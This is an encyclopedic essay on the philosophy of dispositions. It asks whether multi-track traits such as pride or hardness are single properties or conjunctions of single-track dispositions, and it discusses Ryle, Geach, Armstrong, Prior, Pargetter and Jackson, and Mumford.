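# Multi-Track Dispositions and Conjunctions of Single-Track Dispositions

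## What a disposition is and what the question asks

A disposition is a property that consists in, or brings with it, facts about how its bearer would or could behave. Fragility, solubility and poisonousness are dispositions of objects and substances; patience, vanity and the smoking habit are dispositions of people. Unlike size or shape, a disposition may never show. A wine glass that sits undamaged in a cupboard for fifty years is fragile the whole time. Philosophers have offered dispositional accounts of belief, colour, value and much else.

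Some dispositions seem to show themselves in only one way, as a smoker's habit does in smoking. Others show themselves in more ways than anyone could list. A proud woman turns down help, remembers slights, will not ask for directions, and takes a joke well in one company and badly in another. Gilbert Ryle drew this contrast in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) and called the simpler kind "single-track"; philosophers now call the other kind "multi-track". Pride, unlike smoking, raises the question of whether it is a property in its own right that gives rise to all this behaviour, or whether "pride" is just a convenient name for a long list of separate dispositions, such as one to refuse help when someone offers it and another to brood when someone gives offence.

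### The glass and the irritable man

A glass breaks when dropped, and an irritable man loses his temper when kept waiting. The drop and the wait are stimuli, the circumstances that set off the behaviour. The breaking and the outburst are manifestations, the behaviour in which the disposition shows itself. A track is one pairing of a stimulus with a manifestation, so breaking when dropped is one track of the glass's fragility. Barbara Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, points out that the same glass might also break because a spoon hits it, a soprano sings at it or something presses on it for a long time, and that an irritable person may get angry at a shout, a polite request to wait or a mere disagreement. Some dispositions have no obvious stimulus. Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023), in *Dispositions and Powers*, give the example of loquaciousness, since talkative people need no prompting.

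The glass is fragile because of something about its molecular structure, and this structure, together with the blow, causes the breaking. Philosophers call such an underlying property the causal basis of the disposition. Nobody can describe the basis of the man's irritability in comparable detail, though it presumably lies somewhere in his brain. The same disposition can also have different bases in different things. A house of cards is as fragile as a wine glass, but the reason has little to do with the molecules in the cards. Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition is identical to its causal basis or is a further property that the basis supports.

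### Conditionals, finks and masks

The usual way to spell out a disposition is with a conditional, a statement of what would happen if something were the case. To call the glass fragile is, roughly, to say that it would break if something struck it. The simple conditional analysis turns this rough link into a definition:

*x* is disposed to *M* when *C* if and only if *x* would *M* if *C* were the case.

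Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all accepted something of this form. The "would" matters because the plain "if ... then" of elementary logic is true whenever its first half is false. On that reading, as Friend and Kimpton-Nye observe, an iron pot that never comes under stress would count as no less fragile than a porcelain vase. Rudolf Carnap ran into this difficulty in the 1930s, when he tried to define words like "soluble" without referring to what would happen.

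Most philosophers now think the simple analysis fails, because outside interference can make the conditional false of an object that has the disposition, or true of one that lacks it. Suppose a sorcerer watches over a fragile vase, ready to make it sturdy the instant anything strikes it. The vase is fragile, yet it would not break if struck. The sorcerer is a fink, something that removes or supplies a disposition just when the stimulus arrives. Packaging is a mask, because it leaves a glass fragile but prevents a blow from breaking it. In David Lewis's example of a mimic, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but a hater of styrofoam would tear it apart on hearing the sound it makes when struck. A common remedy is to say that the glass would break if struck, *other things being equal*, where finks, masks and mimics make things unequal. Critics answer that this qualification empties the claim,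 leaving only that the glass would break unless it did not. Even its defenders can use it only against interference, and it does not rescue a conditional that names the wrong stimulus, which is why Vetter can set finks and masks aside when she argues about tracks.

### Everyday names and spelled-out names

The phrase "disposed to break if struck" specifies a stimulus and a manifestation, while "fragile" specifies neither. In 2003 Sungho Choi called dispositions described in the first way "canonical" and those described in the second way "conventional". Alexander Bird later preferred "overt" and "covert". With this distinction, philosophers can first translate an everyday word into one or more canonical dispositions and then analyse those with conditionals, as Lewis did in 1997.

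Translating an everyday name like "fragility" into one that spells out a stimulus and a manifestation is hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006, revised 2018) lists some of the awkward cases. Shattering and cracking surely count as manifestations of fragility, but it is less clear whether splintering, breaking cleanly in two, or the collapse of a house of cards do. Striking is a stimulus, but it is less clear whether twisting and shaking are too. Talk of multi-track dispositions starts with cases like this, where one everyday name seems to need several spelled-out names to capture it.

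Some dispositions only appear to have several tracks. Arsenic may be poisonous to humans, dogs and birds, but this does not give poisonousness three tracks. Someone who calls a substance poisonous normally has one kind of eater in mind, and the word picks out a different disposition when the eater changes. Similarly, "eaten without an antidote" does not add a track, because it describes the same stimulus as "eaten", only more carefully. A fair count of tracks keeps the context fixed and uses one description of the stimulus.

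### What makes a disposition multi-track?

Even philosophers who follow those rules get different totals, because they count different things. Ryle counted manifestations. Brittle things all manifest their brittleness in nearly the same way, by flying into fragments, whereas hard things manifest their hardness in many ways, so he treated brittleness as a simple model and hardness as a complicated one. Much of the current debate about powers (dispositions understood as real, irreducible and causally effective properties) still uses this way of counting. Carruth (2018), in *Emergence, Reduction and the Identity and Individuation of Powers*, frames the issue as whether each power has just one type of manifestation or can be directed towards several.

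The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an everyday disposition multi-track if it corresponds to more than one pairing of stimulus and manifestation. Even a disposition with a single manifestation has two tracks if it has two stimuli, so the number of tracks depends on how finely one divides the stimuli. The same entry treats an electron's charge as multi-track because the force on the electron would differ at each distance from another charge, which makes each exact distance a separate stimulus.

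Vetter asks whether any single conditional is adequate to the disposition, which requires no counting. An adequate conditional must pass two tests. First, everything that has the disposition must satisfy the conditional, other things being equal. Second, whenever a thing manifests the disposition, it must do so by undergoing the stimulus and giving the response that the conditional specifies. If no conditional passes both tests, the disposition is multi-track.

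Ryle gave brittleness as an example of a single-track disposition, but he wrote that to call glass brittle is to say that it would fly into fragments if struck *or strained*, which are two stimuli. A conditional about striking alone leaves out glass that breaks under strain, which is surely brittle too. A conditional about being struck or strained is false of a glass that a blow would shatter but that would survive the slight strain it is most likely to meet. Vetter therefore argues that brittleness is multi-track by her definition, as is nearly every disposition whose stimulus comes in degrees.

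| Disposition | By kinds of manifestation | By stimulus–manifestation pairs | By the lack of one adequate conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| To break if struck with exactly 8.35 newtons | single-track | single-track | single-track, so far as Vetter's argument goes |
| To break if struck | single-track | single-track, unless each force counts separately | multi-track |
| Brittleness | single-track | multi-track | multi-track |
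| Hardness | multi-track | multi-track | multi-track |

Ryle and Vetter therefore do not contradict each other about brittleness, since he means that brittle things respond alike and she means that no single "if" clause covers all the occasions on which they respond. For the same reason, a proof that almost all dispositions are multi-track in her sense does little to show that almost all of them resemble pride, where the responses vary as much as the occasions.

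### Three questions about the bundle

People who ask "Is the trait anything over and above the bundle of its tracks?" may want to know any of three things.

People who ask whether a multi-track disposition is a conjunction of single-track ones may be asking whether a word like "hard" or "proud" means the same as a list of conditionals. They may instead be asking whether the property behind the word is made up of single-track dispositions. On the conjunction view, a multi-track disposition is nothing more than its single-track dispositions, possessed together. On the unity view, it is one property, and its tracks are not parts of it. Or they may want an explanation of why the tracks go together, so that a thing with one of them can be expected to have the rest.

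Hardness shows how the answers can differ. Ryle held that in calling an object hard we mean that it would resist deformation, give out a sharp sound if struck, hurt us if we ran into it, make springy things bounce off it, "and so on indefinitely". If so, the meaning of "hard" is an endless list that nobody has ever learned in full. Materials scientists use the word more narrowly. Wikipedia's *Hardness* defines it as a measure of resistance to localised plastic deformation, that is, to lasting damage such as a dent or a scratch. On this usage, we discover that hard things give out a sharp sound when struck, but this is not part of what "hard" means. An engineer can therefore answer the question about meaning with a firm no, and Ryle with something like a yes, without disagreeing about any hard object.

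Neither answer settles whether the property itself is simple or complex. Vetter explains why with two invented colour words. Let "grue" apply to things that are green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise, and "bleen" to things that are blue if observed before it and green otherwise. Then a green thing is one that is either grue and observed before the date or bleen and observed after it. This description is correct, but it does not make greenness complex. Similarly, an endless list of conditionals may be true of hard things even though hardness itself is simple. Conversely, a single word may stand for several properties. *Disentangling dispositions from powers* argues that the dispositions we ascribe to an object do not match its actual properties one to one, since one power or several together may make a single ascription true.

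Strong bonds between molecules generally underlie the hardness of solids, and they help to explain why what resists denting tends to resist scratching too. The explanation is only partial, because solids behave in complicated ways under force. Engineers measure scratch, indentation and rebound hardness separately, and the results also depend on stiffness, ductility and other properties. The pain of walking into a hard wall depends on our nerves as well as on the wall. Both sides of the dispute over what makes up hardness can accept this partial explanation. A unity theorist will take the bonds as a sign that hardness is a single property. A conjunction theorist can reply that the bonds explain why the dispositions in the bundle occur together, but that hardness is still a bundle.

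An artificial case shows the opposite pattern. Suppose someone coins a word for things that are both brittle and soluble in water. By definition, the word's meaning lists two items and the property is a compound of two dispositions. But nothing explains in general why the two dispositions should occur together, and glass is brittle without being soluble in water.

Repeating the trait's name is not an explanation. Friend and Kimpton-Nye discuss the old complaint about soporific drugs. A medicine's being soporific may explain why a particular patient fell asleep, but not why the medicine sends people to sleep. To explain that, we need to know that it is an opioid and what opioids do. Similarly, someone who says that a man shouts at waiters and sulks at home because he is irritable may have explained both behaviours, or may only have described them again.

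An account of multi-track dispositions should explain what makes two tracks belong to the same disposition. Choi (2025), in *Vetter on Multi-Track Dispositions*, objects that Vetter never says under what conditions two apparently unrelated dispositions belong to the same disposition, and thinks this omission ruins her discussion. The obvious candidate is a shared causal basis, provided that the basis can differ from one bearer to another. The structure that lets a glass break when struck also lets it break under strain, while a house of cards has a different basis. Nobody can yet identify a structure that unites the tracks of an irritable man's disposition in this way.

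## Ryle's distinction between uniform and varied dispositions (1949)

Ryle wrote *The Concept of Mind* to attack a picture of the mind that he traced to Descartes and nicknamed "the ghost in the machine", not to find a structure that would unite an irritable man's outbursts and sulks. On this picture, thinking and willing go on in a private place no one else can enter and cause people's visible conduct, and words such as "believes", "clever" and "proud" refer to what happens there. Ryle replied that many of these words signify dispositions. He distinguished uniform from varied dispositions because he thought that philosophers who accepted this tended to make another mistake.

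### Smokers, herd animals and Elizabeth Bennet

Ryle started with the brittleness of glass and his own smoking. A habitual smoker is still a smoker while he sleeps, lectures or attends a funeral. "Brittle" and "smoker" are easy to explain because the behaviour is much the same each time. Pipe smokers, for instance, fill, light and draw on a pipe. He called the exercises of these single-track dispositions "nearly uniform".

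Ryle thought these simple models help at first but mislead anyone who takes them as typical. His list of what we mean by "hard" had no end, and he held that unpacking all we convey by calling an animal gregarious would likewise take an infinite series of different if-then statements. Human character is more varied still. To show the particular kind of pride that marks Elizabeth Bennet, the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen had to describe what Elizabeth does, says, thinks and feels in a great many situations. Austen could not have written that this pride was just "the tendency to do this, whenever a situation of that sort arose".

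Three chapters later, Ryle approached the distinction through grammar. A cow is a ruminant, and at certain moments we can say that it is ruminating, just as we can say that a cigarette smoker is smoking a cigarette. But elastic things do not "elasticate". We need different verbs to say that they contract after being stretched, expand after being squeezed, or bounce. Similarly, we expect roughly one kind of action from a cigarette smoker but a wide range from a greedy man. Ryle called the general words "determinable" and the specific ones "determinate", terms that philosophers also use for the relation between a general property such as red and a specific form of it such as scarlet.

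The grammatical test is rough. Ryle said only that the verbs are "apt to" differ, and he admitted intermediate cases, since we will speak with some qualms of a doctor as "doctoring" someone. English also has the verb "to bully", though bullying takes many forms, such as threats, mockery and exclusion. More importantly, generality comes in degrees, whereas "single-track" sounds all-or-nothing. "Smoker", for example, is already more general than "pipe smoker". If the chapter V passage gives Ryle's considered view, there is a scale from the smoking habit to Elizabeth's pride, with no point at which a disposition stops being simple.

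### The solicitor behind locked doors

Ryle's best illustration of the mistake is a solicitor, who drafts wills, defends clients and witnesses signatures. Nobody sees him "solicitoring" as a separate activity. Someone who assumed that every profession must have its own special activity would have to conclude that he did his solicitoring in secret.

According to Ryle, philosophers recognise that "believes" signifies a disposition but wrongly assume that a disposition must show itself in one characteristic way, as the habit of smoking does. They conclude that there must be an act of believing or judging, and since nobody has observed such an act in anyone else, they place it inside the believer's mind. But a man who believes that the earth is round draws conclusions from this, imagines things in the light of it, and says and does a great deal that fits it. If we found all this, we would credit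 him with the belief even if we knew that he never repeated the thought to himself. Conversely, if a skater assures everyone that the ice will hold but keeps to the edge of the pond, calls his children away from the middle and watches the lifebelts, he has doubts, however often he repeats the sentence.

This argument removes one reason for positing a hidden act behind every trait word, but it does not show that there are no hidden acts. Alston (1971), in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, separated two claims that he thought Ryle had conflated, one about what our concepts mean and the other about what mental states are. Even if "believes" means nothing more than a set of if-then statements, the state that makes those statements true may also involve something going on in the believer. Alston quoted Ryle's inference that a skill is not a happening at all because it is a disposition or a complex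 of dispositions, and denied that the conclusion follows. Ryle did have other arguments against hidden acts themselves, which do not depend on the variety of a disposition's exercises. For example, he argued that doing something attentively cannot consist in inwardly monitoring what one does, because people can also monitor attentively or inattentively, and so each act of monitoring would need another.

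Ryle also used the distinction to separate intelligence from habit. He wrote that drill builds habits, in which each performance is a replica of the last, while training produces abilities in which earlier performances modify later ones. An army recruit can learn by drill to slope arms, but he has to be trained to shoot or to read a map. We therefore can't tell from one bull's-eye whether a soldier is a good shot. We look at whether he gets close again when the wind rises or the target moves, whether he checks his breathing before he fires, and what advice he gives the next man. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, objects that this contrast between skill and habit relies on two senses of "automatically", one used to explain how someone succeeds without paying attention and the other to explain why a performance goes wrong. Hertzberg holds that the contrast dissolves once we keep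 these apart. The objection does not affect the distinction between uniform and varied exercises, since hardness has varied exercises without any intelligence.

### Inference-tickets

Ryle compared trait ascriptions to laws of nature. A law, he said, is a season ticket that entitles its holder to move from one factual statement to another. "John Doe knows French" works similarly, though it is about one man. Anyone who knows it is true can infer, from the fact that John Doe read a telegram in French, that he understood it. The sentence allows us to predict and explain what John Doe does, and sometimes to change it, but it does not describe an incident or report an additional fact behind the incidents. Ryle called such sentences "inference-tickets".

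Ryle expected resistance from people who think that every true statement describes something that exists or happens. They would ask how it can be true that a wire conducts electricity unless something is going on in the wire now. He answered that we often know that a wire conducts, or that a man knows French, without having found any hidden process. We infer the supposed process from what the wire or the man does. If our ordinary inferences needed "rails" to run on, so would the inference to the rails, and so on without end.

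This reply has some force where the only evidence for the hidden process is the behaviour it is meant to explain, but much less where scientists can examine the process in other ways, as they can examine the structure of glass without breaking it. In *Ryle's Behaviorism*, Place (1999) quotes a related complaint from *Mental Acts* (1957) by the British logician Peter Geach. Geach argued that a physicist who wants to know how magnetised iron differs from unmagnetised iron would be impatient with the answer that certain if-then statements are true of one and not of the other. He also joked that, on Ryle's view, to say that rubber has begun to lose its elasticity is to say that an inference-ticket is about to expire. Ryle had allowed for such sentences by saying that tickets may be short-term or long-term, but the joke still counts against him, since the ticket expires because the rubber has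 changed. Place, who defended the link between dispositions and conditionals, agreed with Geach here. He thought that by calling causal laws licences to infer, Ryle had turned a question about what properties things have into one about what sentences are true of them.

The ticket view has consequences for each of the three questions about the trait and the bundle of its tracks. It is attractive as an account of meaning because it explains how we can understand a trait term without learning an endless list of conditionals, just as we can use a season ticket without a list of every possible journey. It also allows for vagueness. Ryle noted that we do not take back the claim that a man knows French just because he failed to follow it when drunk or in a panic, or because he could not understand a highly technical treatise.

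Ryle's view undercuts both sides of the debate over whether pride is one property or many. The conjunction view and the unity view both assume that "proud" stands for some disposition or dispositions that a proud person has, and they disagree about how many. If "she is proud" does not ascribe an attribute in this way, there are no such dispositions to count. Ryle did not always keep to this view. He sounded like a conjunction theorist when he described marksmanship as a complex of skills.

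The ticket view also does not explain why the tracks go together. "He understood the telegram because he knows French" explains one event by bringing it under a general truth about the man, but it does not explain why someone who can read a telegram can usually also manage a telephone call. Place thought the corresponding question about glass was for scientists to answer, not Ryle.

On Ryle's account, "He boasted from vanity" means that the man boasted and that this fits a general truth about him: whenever he sees a chance of winning other people's admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them. Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, repeats Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 objection that a man may act from vanity once without being vain, and concludes that Ryle mistook a motive for a character trait. As an account of the trait, however, the formula covers boasting,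 name-dropping and expensive clothes with a single "whenever", because they all serve the same aim. Longworth (2025) finds something similar in Ryle's view of factual knowledge, which on this reading is a capacity to act or react in the light of what one knows. A shared aim could be what makes several tracks belong to one trait, even where nobody can point to a shared causal basis. This won't work for hardness, which has no aim, and it is far from obvious what single aim would cover everything Elizabeth Bennet does out of pride.

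### Did Ryle equate a trait with a long list?

Many philosophers have read Ryle as a behaviourist, someone who holds that talk about the mind is really talk about behaviour. Jason Stanley gives a recent version of this reading in *Know How* (2011), which argues against Ryle that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. The blog post *Ryle and Behaviorism* quotes the main passage, in which Stanley grants that Ryle did not identify a mental capacity with a disposition to one kind of behaviour. But Stanley thinks Ryle's warnings still allow us to identify each capacity with "a very lengthy and complex disjunction of purely physical dispositions", which might be too long to write out in a finite time.

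Julia Tanney rejects this reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*. She argues that Ryle never proposed to translate statements about the mind into conditionals about behaviour. He "unpacked" mental words with conditionals to remind readers that we have public ways of settling whether someone is vain or believes something, which would be impossible if the words referred to private events. She points out that such a translation would fail anyway, because a slight change in circumstances can defeat any proposed conditional, and because stating the exceptions may require mentioning the person's other thoughts, which makes the analysis circular. Tanney (2017), in *Gilbert Ryle on Propositions, Propositional Attitudes, and Theoretical Knowledge*, goes further and denies that Ryle was offering any theory of dispositions. She reads his examples as correcting theories that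 would leave mental words unable to do their ordinary work.

Stanley's words "purely physical" are hard to reconcile with Ryle's book. Ryle wrote that the exercises of knowing how include deeds a person only imagines and words a person hears in his head, and that Austen had to portray her heroine's thoughts and feelings as well as her actions. Owens (2014), who also denies that Ryle was a behaviourist, draws on this part of Ryle's work to develop a view on which beliefs, desires and character traits are dispositions to act, think and feel. Owens takes the label for this view from Eric Schwitzgebel's later work on dispositions.

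The claim about a list is harder to dismiss. If Ryle held consistently to the ticket view, he cannot have thought that a capacity is identical with a list of dispositions, because he did not think that a capacity word names an item of that sort. Tanney has the stronger argument on this point. But some of Ryle's remarks, like the one about skills, are about what mental capacities are and not just what words mean, and Stanley's reading is based on these.

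If knowing French were a disjunction of dispositions, any one of them would be enough, so a tourist who could only order coffee in French would know French. A conjunction would require all of them, so a fluent speaker who lacked engineering vocabulary would not know French. Ryle's standard lies between the two, as we expect someone who knows French to cope pretty well with most ordinary tasks. To express this with conjunctions and disjunctions, one would have to take every large enough selection of tasks and say that the person can manage all the tasks in at least one selection. The result is a disjunction of conjunctions, which may be what Stanley had in mind. Someone who holds the conjunction view could adopt it too, though "large enough" would stay as vague as "knows French".

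### Improvisation and infinite lists

*Ryle and Behaviorism* gives a more principled reason for thinking that no list could capture an intelligent capacity. Someone who argues well has to meet objections that nobody has raised before and connect evidence that nobody has connected. He innovates, so he is not choosing from a set of responses he already had. The post concludes that no series of statements, finite or infinite, can capture intelligence.

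The argument does rule out a finite list that someone draws up in advance. Ryle's careful driver has not foreseen the runaway donkey, and a manual for careful drivers would not mention it. But before any donkey appears, it can already be true that he would cope if one ran into the road, even if nobody has thought of that conditional. A clearer example is a girl who has learned to add. She can do sums that no one has ever set, so no finite list of sums covers her ability. But a short rule generates an infinite list that does: for any two numbers of manageable length, she would usually reach their sum, given time and paper. Her meeting new cases is therefore no objection to this list.

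Ryle did not rule out an infinite series of conditionals, as his remarks on "gregarious" show. Alston defined a word as purely dispositional if a statement applying it to someone means the same as a conditional or a conjunction of conditionals. He accordingly allowed that a word could be purely dispositional even if no finite list of conditionals exhausted its meaning, provided that every partial analysis contained only conditionals.

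Improvisation makes the conditionals harder to specify. Before the donkey appears, there may be no fact about whether the driver would brake or swerve. If so, the only true conditional is that he would do something sensible. In the girl's case, we can say what a correct answer is without mentioning her ability, because arithmetic determines it. But we judge what counts as a sensible response to a donkey on a wet road with a lorry behind by asking what a careful driver would do. So it seems that only people who already understand the word "careful" can continue the infinite list for it. This is a serious objection to defining "careful" by a list. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a person's carefulness consists in infinitely many dispositions, because that could be true even if we could identify those dispositions only by using the word. A conjunction theorist who gives this reply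 still has to explain why those dispositions, and no others, belong on the same list.

### Geach's gardener

Geach's best-known objection concerns the items on the list rather than their number. Ryle had described a gardener who expects rain: he leaves the watering can in the toolshed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. Geach replied that a gardener who expects rain would do this *if he wanted the garden to thrive*. A disgruntled servant who wanted it ruined would expect the same rain and act differently. Samuel Johnson once did penance by standing in the rain in the market-place at Uttoxeter. Geach suggested that Johnson may have begun by standing there bareheaded until the threatened shower fell, and that someone who did not know he wanted to do penance would not recognise this as the behaviour of a man who expected to get wet.

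The belief that it will rain has no track of its own, because it may lead a man to fetch his coat or to take off his hat, depending on what he wants. Other critics, Place noted, had pointed out that the reverse is also true, since a man who wants to stay dry will do different things depending on what he believes will keep him dry. If this is right, nobody can list the individual tracks of a belief without mentioning the person's desires, or those of a desire without mentioning the person's beliefs.

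One reply is to write the desires into the conditionals. Alston gives an example of a conditional that might belong to the analysis of "he believes that his boss is coming to dinner": if he wants to please his boss, and knows that the boss likes Scotch and that there is none in the house, he will buy some. Each track now has a definite stimulus and a definite manifestation. But the stimulus includes a want and two pieces of knowledge, which on Ryle's account are themselves dispositions with endlessly varied exercises. The reply therefore doesn't help a behaviourist who hoped to replace mental words with physical ones. It is also a problem for the conjunction theorist, because the single-track dispositions were meant to be simpler than the trait they compose. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, later tried to define beliefs and desires all together, by their joint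 effects on conduct. This may be possible, but it gives up the idea that each trait has its own list of conditionals.

Place thought the objection proved less than its supporters believed, and drew a comparison with Ohm's law. The current through a wire depends on both the voltage across it and its resistance. At 12 volts, a resistance of 2 ohms lets 6 amperes through and a resistance of 4 ohms lets 3 through, so nobody can work out the current from the voltage or the resistance alone. Resistance can still be a disposition, and so can belief, even though it yields predictions only in combination with desire. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from Geach's cases that beliefs are not dispositions at all, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to specify beliefs one by one. An engineer can measure the voltage without first knowing the wire's resistance, whereas much of our evidence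 about what people want comes from conduct that we interpret by assuming what they believe.

On Tanney's reading, Ryle has a simpler defence. A translation of "he expects rain" that mentioned the gardener's wishes would be circular if it were meant to eliminate mental words, but an inference-ticket is not meant to do that. People who use the ticket already know a good deal about the gardener and combine that knowledge with it. Geach's cases then show only that the ticket is seldom valid on its own, which Ryle had already conceded about knowing French.

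The objection also applies more strongly to some dispositions than to others. Hard things resist denting no matter what anyone wants. A vain man's wish for admiration is already part of his vanity, so to predict what he will do we mainly need to know what he thinks people admire. The objection is strongest for beliefs, because almost any desire can combine with them, and the list of a belief's tracks needs a different entry for each desire.

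## One underlying property behind many manifestations: Armstrong, Mumford and Mellor (1968–2000)

Suppose one of two glasses on a shelf is fragile, the other is toughened, and nobody is dropping either. For Ryle, calling the first glass "fragile" entitles us to infer that it would break if dropped, but does not report an extra fact about it. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong and the Cambridge philosopher Hugh Mellor found this incredible. They thought the two glasses must differ in some way now. In *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions*, Mellor (2000) also used Ryle's comparison of disposition statements to tickets for making inferences against him. "The glass drops" does not logically imply "the glass breaks", so something other than logic has to make the inference safe. Mellor repeated A. J. Ayer's remark that nobody would have a reason to issue these tickets unless there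 were trains to use them on.

Philosophers who agreed looked for the property that makes it safe to draw inferences from a trait word such as "proud". If a single property of a proud woman explains why she refuses help, remembers slights and will not ask for directions, then her pride seems to be a single disposition, even though it shows in many ways.

### Armstrong: the disposition is its basis

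Mellor (2015) explains in *Truthmaking vs Physicalism* that Armstrong agreed with Ryle that beliefs and desires are dispositions but rejected what Ryle inferred from this. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), Armstrong instead proposed a "realist" theory of dispositions. According to the summary in *Dispositions, states and causes*, an article in *Analysis*, a thing has a disposition when it is in some state that causes the manifestations, or would cause them if there were any. This state must in principle be describable without disposition words, as a chemist might describe the arrangement of atoms in glass. Philosophers call properties described in this way "categorical", and their usual examples are shapes and structures.

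Armstrong then identified the disposition with the state. He argued that brittleness is by definition whatever property causes things to break when struck. Scientists discover that in glass this property is a certain microstructure, so the brittleness of the glass is that microstructure. He thought this was only contingently true, since brittleness would have been a different property if a different one had played that causal role. Mellor had little patience with the general eagerness to make dispositions respectable in this way. In a 1974 remark quoted in Paterson's *Doxastic Dispositions* (2018), he compared the practice to a shotgun wedding with "some decently real categorical property".

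Armstrong's theory can support the unity view, because one state can have many effects. Perhaps a single state of the proud woman's brain makes her refuse help on Monday and brood over a slight on Tuesday, in which case her pride is that state. But the theory does not guarantee a single state. If one state causes the refusals and another causes the brooding, then by Armstrong's reasoning her pride is the two states together, which suits the conjunction view better.

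### Prior, Pargetter and Jackson: the disposition is a further property

Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson rejected Armstrong's identification in *Three theses about dispositions* (1982). They held that every disposition has a causal basis, that the disposition is distinct from its basis, and that the disposition has no causal role. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of their arguments, we suppose the world is deterministic and somebody knocks an object. If the object is determined not to break, it is not fragile. If it is determined to break, some property of it must be sufficient, together with the knock, for the breaking, and this property is the basis. The disposition is distinct from its basis because some things are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between molecules. If fragility were identical with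 both properties, they would be identical with each other, and they are not. The disposition has no causal role because the basis and the knock are already enough to break the object.

Prior and Jackson went on to develop the view that fragility is a second-order property, that of *having some property or other* that makes a thing break when struck. Similarly, a woman who owns a bicycle and a man who owns a van both own some vehicle or other, but the bicycle gets the woman to work. Critics think it is wrong to deny that fragility causes anything, and Jonathan Schaffer has questioned the argument for denying it. He points out that when a big round rock breaks a window, each half of the rock would have been enough, yet both halves are causes.

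Prior, Pargetter and Jackson defined a basis by the disposition's characteristic stimulus and characteristic manifestation, in the singular. To extend the definition to pride, we have to decide where "some property or other" belongs. We might mean that a proud person has some property that is responsible for all the tracks, which makes pride a unity. Or we might mean that for each track she has some property that is responsible for it, perhaps a different one each time, which makes her pride just a conjunction of single-track dispositions. The definition is compatible with both readings. It also allows a "property-complex" to serve as a basis, so several unrelated properties could count as one.

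### Mumford: one property under two descriptions

Stephen Mumford's *Dispositions* (1998) combined parts of both views. He wanted dispositions to be causes, as Armstrong did, but accepted that fragile things have different bases. Ryder's *Critical Notice of Stephen Mumford's Dispositions* reconstructs the argument in detail.

Mumford started from the claim that dispositions are real and lasting properties. In the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* the same year, he called a disposition a persisting state or condition that makes its manifestation possible. He held that dispositional and categorical terms are "two different modes of denoting the very same properties", not names for two sorts of property. "Soluble" is a dispositional term because we know from its meaning what the property does, while a term for a crystal structure is categorical because we have to investigate to learn what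 that structure does.

Mumford counted a term as dispositional if applying it entails a conditional. Mellor had objected that "triangular" also passes this test, since if someone correctly counted a triangle's corners, they would get three. Mumford replied that this depends on the laws of nature, and that under different laws a reliable way of counting might mislead us. To deal with finks and masks, he put one conditional inside another: if conditions are ideal, then if something strikes the glass, the glass breaks. What counts as ideal depends on the context in which someone calls the glass fragile. Ryder doubts that this works. Suppose that the substances we call poisons are good for us, and harm us only in combination with something in our drinking water. Since drinking water is an ordinary condition, Mumford has to count these substances as poisonous, but if we learned the truth, we would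 probably stop calling them poisons, or at least hesitate.

At the centre of the book is a functionalist account of disposition terms. To ascribe a disposition is to ascribe a property by its functional role, much as "the caretaker" picks someone out by a job. The account has two clauses. What makes a property *d* a disposition is that, as a conceptual truth, *d* causally mediates between stimulus events and manifestation events. What makes it the type of disposition it is, such as fragility instead of solubility, is the particular stimulus and manifestation events that it connects. The argument for identity is then very short:

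1. The disposition *d* is the occupant of causal role *R*. (This follows from the functionalist account.)
2. The categorical base *c* is the occupant of causal role *R*. (Scientists find this out.)
3. Therefore *d* is *c*.

This resembles Armstrong's argument, but for Mumford neither description has priority. He did not think that the structure is what is really there and that "fragile" is only a convenient way of talking about it. He also restricted the conclusion to instances. The fragility of this glass is identical with this glass's structure, and the fragility of that teacup with its own, different structure, but fragility in general is not identical with any structure. This avoided the contradiction that Prior, Pargetter and Jackson had derived from the variety of bases.

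### Objections to the identity of instances

Prior had complained in 1985 that this move makes the notion of an instance obscure, because it is unclear how an instance of fragility can also be an instance of a certain structure if the two are different properties. Ryder develops this complaint into an argument. If fragility is a single property that the glass and the teacup share, then their instances of it must be exactly alike. According to Mumford, each object's instance of fragility is its structure. The two structures must therefore be exactly alike, but they are not.

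Mumford answered that a theory like his needs only one attribute of the glass, which makes both descriptions of it true, and that the two descriptions need not apply to all the same things. Ryder thinks Mumford should have stopped there and not counted fragility as a second property with instances of its own. This repair is attractive, but "fragile" would then describe one property in glass and another in china, and there would be no property of fragility that all fragile things share.

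Paterson raises a different difficulty in *The Identity Theory*. A vial contains two chemicals, each deadly on its own. By Mumford's reasoning, the vial's poisonousness is identical with the presence of the first chemical and also with the presence of the second, although these are plainly different. Mumford could reply that the poisonousness is the presence of both chemicals together. But if Jones is immune to the first chemical and Smith to the second, and both drink from the vial and die, the poisonousness kills both. If it consisted in the two chemicals together, each chemical would have contributed to both deaths, but each contributed to only one. Another reply is that the poisonousness is the presence of one chemical *or* the other. Paterson answers that anyone who accepts either-or properties could have said the same about fragility in general, and would never have needed to retreat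 to instances.

The old complaint about soporific drugs also threatens Mumford's claim that dispositions are causes. He replied that a claim can be true even if it is too trivial to explain anything. If "soporific" partly means "having what causes sleep", then it is true but uninformative to say that this property causes sleep. Ryder objects that this assumes the functionalist reading of the word, which is what the critic disputes. Owens rejects that reading and argues that we do not, and cannot, ascribe dispositions by picking out internal states. On this view, philosophers who look for such states repeat Descartes' mistake of treating the mind as a causal system. The complaint has more force against a theory of character than against a theory of glass, because we can examine the structure of glass directly.

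Mumford also defended his functionalism against Ullin Place, who thought that dispositions are marked by a kind of directedness towards their manifestations, as thoughts are directed towards what they are about. *Intentionality and the physical* (Mumford 1999) argues that this view comes uncomfortably close to attributing minds to objects such as glasses, and that functional roles offer the same advantages without this problem.

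### One instance, several dispositions

Mumford allowed that a single property instance can be an instance of two distinct dispositions. Ryder explains this with sugar, whose structure makes it both dissolve in water and taste sweet. Solubility and sweetness are different dispositions because their causal roles differ, but in a particular lump of sugar, one property instance plays both roles.

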